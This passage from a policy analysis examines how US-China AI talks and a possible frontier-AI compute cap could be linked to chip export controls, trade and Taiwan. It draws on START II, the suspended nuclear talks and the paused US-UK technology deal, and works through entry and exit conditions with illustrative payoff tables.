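**The trade truce** is a pause in the tariff war of 2025. The September summit extended it by two months, according to the Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). BigGo Finance reports that the leaders agreed in Shenzhen to maintain it beyond January. But Reuters, the stronger source, reports in an article carried by AsiaOne that any further extension depends on a meeting between Trump and Xi in Miami in mid-December.

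The two governments have kept much of the trade agenda separate from technology. A new Board of Trade, which first met on 13 November, handles tariff cuts on "non-sensitive" goods such as farm products. The Council on Foreign Relations observed that this leaves advanced chips, AI, export controls and Taiwan "outside the room". Long and colleagues' model of separate agreements suggests that, with the issues kept apart, a dispute over chips need not end the tariff cuts. But neither side can easily use those cuts to win concessions on AI.

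**Rare earths** are metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. China restricted exports of them in 2025 in response to American tariffs, so the two governments are openly bargaining over rare earths and trade together. In September the White House said the two sides were working to return shipments to "appropriate levels". Neither government has publicly made either rare earth supplies or the AI dialogue a condition for the other.

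**Chip exports** are the issue most closely tied to AI, because companies need advanced chips to train and run the most capable models. Beijing came to the May summit hoping to head off new American tariffs and export controls, according to *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). But on 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department moved to tighten limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The rule took effect on the day of the meeting. Bessent said the next day that remote access had been restricted, according to the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

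Xi still met Trump and discussed AI with him. If China had made the talks strictly conditional on the United States adding no new chip controls, Xi would have had good reason to refuse. This is only one episode, and China's response may be slow. China could also have delayed the November dialogue in protest, which would explain the lack of reports about it, but there is no direct evidence of that.

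How much the United States could get for relaxing its controls is also uncertain. Bessent said that the best chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, a second-tier model, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them while China built up its own chip industry. He had an interest in playing down how much the controls hurt China. If he is right about the orders, the United States would get little for offering to sell more H200s, but might get much more for allowing access to better chips or to chips rented abroad.

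Because the Commerce Department set the new rule by regulation, a president can usually loosen such controls without a vote in Congress. That makes them easier to offer in a negotiation than the missile defence texts were in 2000. It also makes a concession less reliable, because the next president could tighten the controls again just as easily.

Taiwan's role is harder to trace because the governments say less about it publicly. The White House left Taiwan out of its summary of the May summit, although it reportedly featured prominently in the private talks, according to The Federal's *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit highlights trade deals*. CSIS thought Beijing was also encouraging the United States to restrain Taiwan. In September the Heritage Foundation (2026) urged Trump to make clear that American arms sales to Taiwan would not become "bargaining leverage in any negotiation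 with Beijing". This advice shows that some in Washington feared such a trade, but it is not evidence that Trump had offered one.

### The nuclear talks China suspended in 2024

American and Chinese officials discussed nuclear arms control in November 2023, their first such meeting in years. On 17 July 2024 Lin Jian, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, announced that China would hold off on a second round. He blamed repeated American arms sales to Taiwan and said that the United States would have to respect China's core interests if the talks were to continue. The State Department replied that China was following Russia in refusing to discuss arms control while it had other disputes with the United States.

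The case is a clear example of issue linkage, because the Chinese government itself gave the reason. No treaty was involved, so China needed no withdrawal clause and gave no notice. It could stop the talks just by not agreeing to a date, and the AI dialogue is equally easy to stop.

It is less clear how much China gave up. The United States wanted the nuclear talks more than China did, since China has the smaller arsenal and was expanding it. China therefore lost little by refusing to meet, and may have found it convenient. It might be slower to stop talks on AI if it expects to gain something from them, such as warning of a serious incident or a chance to argue against chip controls.

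China also applied the link selectively. It had suspended regular talks among officials on nuclear arms because of arms sales to Taiwan. Four months later, while that dispute continued, Xi and Biden made a short statement on AI and nuclear weapons, agreeing that humans should control the weapons. This suggests that a crisis over Taiwan would threaten a working dialogue on AI more than it would threaten summit declarations. Officials would need that dialogue to work out the details that the declarations leave open.

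### The Tech Prosperity Deal between the United States and Britain

The United States and Britain signed their technology agreement on 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit. It covers AI, civil nuclear energy and quantum technology. The White House published the full text as *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*. Much of the AI part is about research, infrastructure and exports, but it also provides for closer cooperation between the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, government bodies that study advanced models. The two were to develop best practices for measuring models, better understand the most capable ones and exchange staff. The memorandum places no limits on AI development.

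Under Section III, the memorandum "becomes operative alongside substantive progress being made" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, a wider trade agreement between the two countries. This reads most naturally as a condition for entry into force. But "alongside" is an odd word for a condition, and the governments could have meant only that they expected both deals to advance together.

| | Article 9 of Russia's START II law | Section III of the US-UK memorandum |
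|---|---|---|
| What had to happen | American ratification of START II and five named texts | "Substantive progress" on the trade deal |
| Who wrote it | Russia's parliament, after the negotiations | Both governments, in a shared text |
| How to tell if it was met | Check whether the United States had ratified | No test; each government could judge for itself |
| How to change it | A new Russian law | Written agreement between the two governments |
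| Status of the agreement | Binding once in force | Never legally binding |

Section III was easier to satisfy or drop than Article 9, because the two governments could declare at any time that progress was good enough. But its vagueness also meant that the British government could not know how much progress would satisfy Washington, whereas Clinton had known exactly which texts Russia wanted ratified. The memorandum's timetable was uncertain too. A ministerial working group was to meet within six months of the date the memorandum became operative, but the text does not say who sets that date.

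The United States paused the deal in December 2025. British officials confirmed the pause on 16 December, and American officials were reportedly frustrated by Britain's online safety rules, digital services tax and food import restrictions, according to the Reuters report in Free Malaysia Today, *US pauses US$40bil technology deal with Britain* (2025). The tax takes 2% of large technology companies' revenue from British users of services such as search engines and social media. It raises about £800 million a year, and the British government had recently confirmed it would keep the tax, according to City AM's *US puts UK tech deal on ice after Budget digital tax move*. One British official called the pause "hardball negotiating". Another denied that the tax was the main cause, according to China Daily, citing the Financial Times.

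According to all the reports, Washington wanted concessions outside the technology deal. Tollison and Willett had thought this use of linkage typical of the 1970s. Slow talks on the trade deal gave the pause some basis in Section III, but Washington does not seem to have cited that section publicly. It could have paused without it, since the memorandum bound neither country. By pausing instead of formally withdrawing, Washington avoided having to give written notice and, if the two governments could not agree on a date, wait 180 days.

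Section III was therefore probably not the cause of the delay. Without it, the United States would still have wanted changes to British tax and regulation, and Britain would still have wanted the technology deal. But the section's wording did make the American pressure easier to justify. The delay may also have had little effect on AI safety work, because the memorandum left existing agreements between the two countries untouched, and the two institutes could continue their work under those agreements.

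Talks on the technology deal restarted in early 2026, but the disputes over the digital tax and online safety continued. Washington later threatened 100% tariffs on countries with digital taxes and warned Britain that this was "not a bluff" (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). In August the new British government, under Andy Burnham, said it was willing to discuss the tax. Reports suggested that the government would replace it only once countries had agreed on a global alternative.

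The deal had still been only partly revived in late October, according to *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026). By then, some of the £31 billion in private investment announced alongside it had fallen through. Britain and the United States are close allies and do not seriously disagree about the AI provisions themselves, yet more than a year after signing the deal they had not fully implemented it.

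## Would a frontier AI agreement fail the same way?

No two governments have agreed to limit the development of frontier AI, so the closest counterparts to START II are proposals from researchers and company leaders. These go back to at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, using principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

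### Entry, withdrawal and chip controls in the proposals

A much more detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation whose researchers fear that AI could cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, whose members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. The limit is strict, since DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, used about three times the permitted computing.

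None of the draft's fifteen articles covers entry into force. Some deadlines run from the date the agreement takes effect, such as the 120 days in which members must register their larger groups of AI chips, but the draft doesn't specify which countries must ratify before then. A legislature could fill that gap with its own condition. An article on entry into force would not prevent this, because START II had one and the Duma added its condition anyway.

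Scher and colleagues would allow withdrawal on almost the same grounds as the ABM Treaty. A member could leave if extraordinary events "related to the subject matter" of the agreement had jeopardised its supreme interests. It would have to give 12 months' notice, twice the ABM Treaty's period, and use that year to give up or permanently disable its larger groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. After it left, other members could still act against it, with sabotage or military force as a last resort, if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks. The United States faced no such consequences when it left the ABM Treaty.

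The draft covers both chip exports and the limit on training. Members could normally sell AI chips to one another but would normally refuse sales to outsiders. Joining would therefore bring relief from export controls, and a legislature could approve that relief and the training limit in a single vote. But Scher and colleagues expect separate agreements to cover different parts of the plan in practice. If governments made one of those agreements depend on another, they would recreate the structure that kept START II from entering into force.

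In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a plan for slowing AI development, though not a draft treaty. AI companies would give outside evaluators continuing access to their work, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. These steps need not happen strictly in order, so the companies would not have to wait for a deal with China.

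In his essay, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and Beijing called the plan a Cold War script, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Amodei did not offer China better access to chips, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he summed up the international step as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

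Other researchers concentrate on verification. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set limits on computing power and four of which leave the limit open. The thresholds for outright bans range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores ways to check limits on research, and warns that such work could also help evaders. IFP, an American research organisation, recommends government research on verification and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, to give the United States "more time and leverage".

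The proposals therefore conflict on chip controls. Scher and colleagues would relax them between members, Amodei would keep them while seeking coordination, and IFP would tighten them to strengthen the American position. Only Scher and colleagues' draft combines a limit on training with better access to chips.

### A hypothetical compute agreement

Suppose that two countries, a chip exporter and a chip importer, agree to ban training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. In return, the exporter promises to relax its export controls, which requires a vote in its legislature. The negotiators could connect the cap and the chip relief in three ways:

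- **Entry condition:** the cap enters into force only after the exporter's legislature approves the relief.
- **Exit condition:** the cap enters into force once both countries ratify it. The importer may leave on six months' notice if the relief has not started within a year, or if the exporter later takes it back.
- **Separate agreements:** one covers the cap and the other covers chips, and neither mentions the other.

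| | The legislature never votes on the relief | The exporter tightens controls later | One country exceeds the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry condition | Neither the cap nor the relief takes effect | The cap continues | The other country may suspend or end the treaty under the general law on breaches |
| Exit condition | The cap applies, and the importer may give notice after a year | The importer may leave or stay | Same as above |
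| Separate agreements | The cap applies without the relief | The cap continues, and the importer can respond only under the chip agreement | Same as above, but the exporter may still owe chips to a country that broke the cap |

If the legislature never votes, the entry condition repeats the failure of START II. Nobody has rejected the agreement, but both countries can keep training larger models. The exit condition avoids this only because it includes a deadline. Without one, the importer would have no event that entitled it to leave, because the legislature would have done nothing.

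The exporter might well tighten its controls later. The United States began easing its ban on advanced chip sales to China in January 2026, when Amodei compared such sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). By November it was tightening its controls again. An entry condition would not protect the importer from such a reversal, because the exporter would already have met the condition. An exit condition would let the importer decide whether to keep the cap, as Russia did with START I. The exit condition would also need to define how much tightening counts, or the importer could use a trivial rule change as an excuse to leave.

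In all three versions, the importer can resume large training runs at any time, but the exporter cannot take back chips it has already delivered. If the importer breaks the cap after receiving the chips, the exporter is worse off than if it had never signed. Separate agreements increase this risk unless the chip agreement lets the exporter stop deliveries after a breach.

### What each version is worth to each side

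An example with invented numbers shows why the importer might still insist on an entry condition. Suppose the exporter gains 6 a year from the cap, while the importer loses 2 because catching up becomes harder. The importer gains 5 a year from chip relief, and the exporter loses 3. With both in place, each country has a net gain of 3 a year, or 15 over five years.

Suppose also that the relief either starts at once or never comes. If it never comes, the importer keeps to the cap for 18 months under the exit condition (the one-year deadline plus six months' notice) and for all five years under separate agreements.

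| | If the relief comes | If the relief never comes | The importer gains on average if the chance of relief is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry condition | Exporter +15, importer +15 | Both 0 | Above zero |
| Exit condition | Exporter +15, importer +15 | Exporter +9, importer −3 | Above 17% |
| Separate agreements | Exporter +15, importer +15 | Exporter +30, importer −10 | Above 40% |

If the importer puts the chance of relief at 30%, it would refuse separate agreements but could accept either condition. The entry condition is then worth 4.5 to each country on average. The exit condition is worth 10.8 to the exporter and 2.4 to the importer, which is more in total but less for the importer.

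The exit condition also changes the exporter's incentives. Under separate agreements, the exporter gains 30 by withholding the relief and only 15 by granting it, so the importer has reason to doubt its promise. Under the exit condition, withholding brings only 9, so granting the relief is the better choice. But if a notice period kept the importer under the cap for more than two and a half years before it could leave, the exporter would again do better by withholding the relief.

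The result depends heavily on the assumption that the cap hurts the importer. A government that feared frontier AI might want the cap for its own sake and need no relief. Scher and colleagues expect leaders who understood the danger to think this way, but they judged that neither Washington nor Beijing was concerned enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

### The case for linkage

The best argument for linkage is that China may otherwise have no reason to sign. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal.

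A slowdown by the United States alone would not achieve much. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. josefely (2026) also argues, in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, that a one-sided slowdown does not work. The United States therefore needs China's participation, and chips are one of the few things it controls that directly affect China's AI development.

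A threat to restrict chips differs from an offer to sell more of them, though both use the same controls. A threat can penalize refusal without making the deal attractive, and China may respond by building up its own chip industry. China's hostile reaction to Amodei's essay suggests that asking for a slowdown while keeping the controls will not appeal to it. An offer of chips might appeal to China, but only if it still wants those chips, and Bessent's account of weak demand for the H200 raises some doubt about that.

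This argument supports linkage during the negotiations more than it supports an entry condition. The importer could agree to the cap because it expects chips, and protect itself with an exit condition in case they never arrive.

### How closely chips resemble missile defence

START II was linked to missile defence for military reasons, and chips are just as directly connected to a cap on training. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* calls computing power the most important ingredient for developing frontier models. The more chips a country holds, the faster it could also break the cap.

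That speed can be estimated from the figures of Scher and colleagues, who measure computing capacity in H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip. At the rate they assume, 10,000 H100s would take almost four months to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, while 100,000 would take about 12 days. If chip relief increased the importer's stock from 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, the exporter would have far less time to detect a forbidden run and respond.

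The limits on American missile defence tied to START II would have made Russia's cuts safer for Russia without making it easier for Russia to cheat. Relaxing chip export controls, by contrast, makes the cap more attractive to the importer but also makes a breach more dangerous for the exporter. The exporter's legislators could therefore have a serious security reason to oppose relaxing the controls even if they strongly supported the cap.

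Legislators' beliefs about AI could also make it hard to assemble a majority for both a cap and chip sales. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* discusses an argument by Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman that a person's position on chip exports depends largely on how near they think superintelligence is. Someone who thinks it is near has reason to want a cap and oppose chip sales, while someone who thinks it is distant may be happy to sell chips but see little need for a cap. Clinton's package of START II and the missile defence texts had a similar weakness.

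Tariffs are much further removed from AI. A tariff on soybeans does not affect how large a model a country can train, so negotiators could drop it from a deal without making the cap less safe. The same is true of most disputes over Taiwan, including American arms sales. But Taiwan is directly tied to chip production, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced processors. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without becoming a party, as it already does for its nuclear facilities. That would let negotiators deal with chip production without first settling Taiwan's status.

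### Which way the differences push

**The pace of AI** makes an unmet condition for entry into force more damaging than it was for START II. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a cap on computing that took two years to enter into force would permit models that would have needed nine times the capped amount at signing. START II waited seven years for Russian ratification, and a delay that long would raise that multiple to more than 2,000. The trend may not continue at the same rate, but Amodei wrote in September that AI progress had become drastically faster since the summer. Leicht and Singer (2026) observed in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that governments already struggle to keep up.

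Exit conditions would also be riskier in an AI agreement than in these arms treaties, because a country could exceed the limits soon after leaving. The ABM Treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal, but its parties had more warning than that because building a missile defence or expanding a missile force takes years. A country with 100,000 H100s could exceed the hypothetical cap within two weeks of leaving, and in six months it could do about 16 times as much computing as the cap allowed for one run. The exit conditions attached to START I and New START did little harm, but those treaties limited weapons that neither side could build so quickly.

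Private companies could make an AI agreement either harder or easier to bring into force. START II limited weapons that governments owned, while a cap on training would mainly restrict companies. Governments might need new laws to enforce it, as the United States did for the Chemical Weapons Convention, and each law would give opponents another chance to block the agreement. But chip makers would profit from looser export controls and could lobby for them, whereas no industry backed the 1997 limits on missile defence.

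Companies can also act without waiting for a treaty. Anthropic has begun working with the outside evaluators that Amodei proposed. Such steps may be easier than limiting development, since the Center for American Progress, a research organisation, noted that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had formally paused after calling for a slower pace.

An AI agreement would be more likely to fail because it would be harder to verify. Inspectors could count missile silos under START I, but a data centre looks much the same whether it is training a forbidden model or running an existing one. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that ideal chip-monitoring devices, able to withstand tampering by a capable state, would take two to five years to develop. Until then, a government may leave the agreement over a suspicion it cannot resolve, and a sceptical legislature has a good reason to demand further conditions.

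The difficulty is smaller for a high cap. Scher and colleagues say intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with 10,000 H100s but cannot reliably find those with fewer than 1,000. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so the sites hardest to find would also be the slowest to break the cap. Several hidden sites working together would be a greater danger, as would training methods that got more out of each chip.

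Chip relief might even improve verification. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, where foreign governments have little idea how developers use them. If the exporter sold chips legally, it could require buyers to accept monitoring. Relief on those terms would help enforce the cap as well as provide an incentive to accept it.

More parties would make an entry condition riskier. Scher and colleagues expect that an American-Chinese agreement without enforcement elsewhere would last only until the next developer caught up, probably in a couple of years. But if ten countries had to ratify the agreement before it took effect, and each had an independent 90% chance of ratifying, it would have only a 35% chance of taking effect. Negotiators could reduce this risk by requiring only American and Chinese ratification at the start.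 They might still need other countries' help to deliver the chip relief, since the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips.

Executive agreements make a repeat of START II less likely. An American president can conclude many international agreements without the Senate's advice and consent, and can usually relax chip controls by regulation, so the hypothetical agreement might not need a vote on that relief. Trump and Xi have used even less formal methods, such as their November understanding on military AI.

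But avoiding the Senate only postpones much of the danger. A new president could restore the controls, so the importer would have more reason to want an exit condition. Congress could also block the relief by law, much as it used defence laws in the late 1990s to stop Clinton from cutting American nuclear forces.

### Drafting remedies and their costs

Negotiators could put measures that both countries already want into separate agreements. Scher and colleagues describe a possible path that begins with joint declarations and chip tracking, continues with secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs, and only then turns to a ban. A dispute over export controls need not delay the early steps if they are separate. Separation also prevents trouble on one issue from spreading to another, as it can in the repeated-game models.

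This works less well for the cap itself, because the importer may refuse to sign without a firm promise of chips. Moving in stages also takes time, and Scher and colleagues warn that chips will spread and secret facilities will become more likely the longer governments wait.

**A waivable condition** would let a government proceed if the other side had done most of what it promised. Putin had no such power under Article 9. A ratification law could let the president waive a condition after consulting parliament, or make the condition lapse after a year unless parliament renewed it. This would weaken the government's leverage, since an exporter that expected a waiver would have less reason to deliver. Legislators who distrust their president may also refuse to grant the power, as the Duma of 1998 probably would have refused Yeltsin.

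**Provisional application**, which START II used only for its ban on transferring heavy missiles, would put parts of the agreement into effect at signature. These could include advance notice of training runs, lists of data centres and perhaps the cap, so that the countries were not free to race ahead while a legislature delayed ratification. Chip deliveries are less suitable because the exporter could not reverse them if ratification failed. The importer might object to accepting the cap before receiving chips, and legislators might resent obligations they had not approved. Provisional application also offers weak protection, because under the Vienna Convention a government can usually end it by telling the other country that it does not intend to join.

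**Graduated suspension** would give governments a way to respond to a breach without leaving the agreement. The exporter could deliver chips in quarterly instalments and stop if inspectors found a breach. If deliveries were late, the importer could first demand consultations, then withhold a trade benefit of similar value, and give notice of withdrawal only if the delay continued. Scher and colleagues' draft would require a government to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days. Inspections should continue throughout, because a government that cannot check the cap will probably assume the other side is exceeding it.

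Governments would find it hard to agree in advance on how serious each breach is. A government might also decide to accept a mild penalty in order to complete one large training run. Even if its chip deliveries were suspended, it would still have the model after the dispute ended.

**Notice periods matched to training time** would have to account for how quickly a departing country could use its chips. If it could break the cap 12 days after leaving, extending the notice period from six months to 12 months would only delay the danger. Scher and colleagues therefore require the country to give up or disable its larger groups of chips before it leaves. That would remove the danger if the country complied, but a government might refuse to join an agreement under which it would lose so much by leaving. A longer notice period would also give an exporter more time to benefit from the cap while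 withholding the chips it had promised.

The exporter could instead rent computing power to the importer from data centres in a third country, and cut off access as soon as the importer gave notice. This would allow a shorter notice period and avoid having to recover chips. But the importer's AI industry would depend on the exporter's goodwill, and a government determined not to remain in second place may find that harder to accept than the cap.
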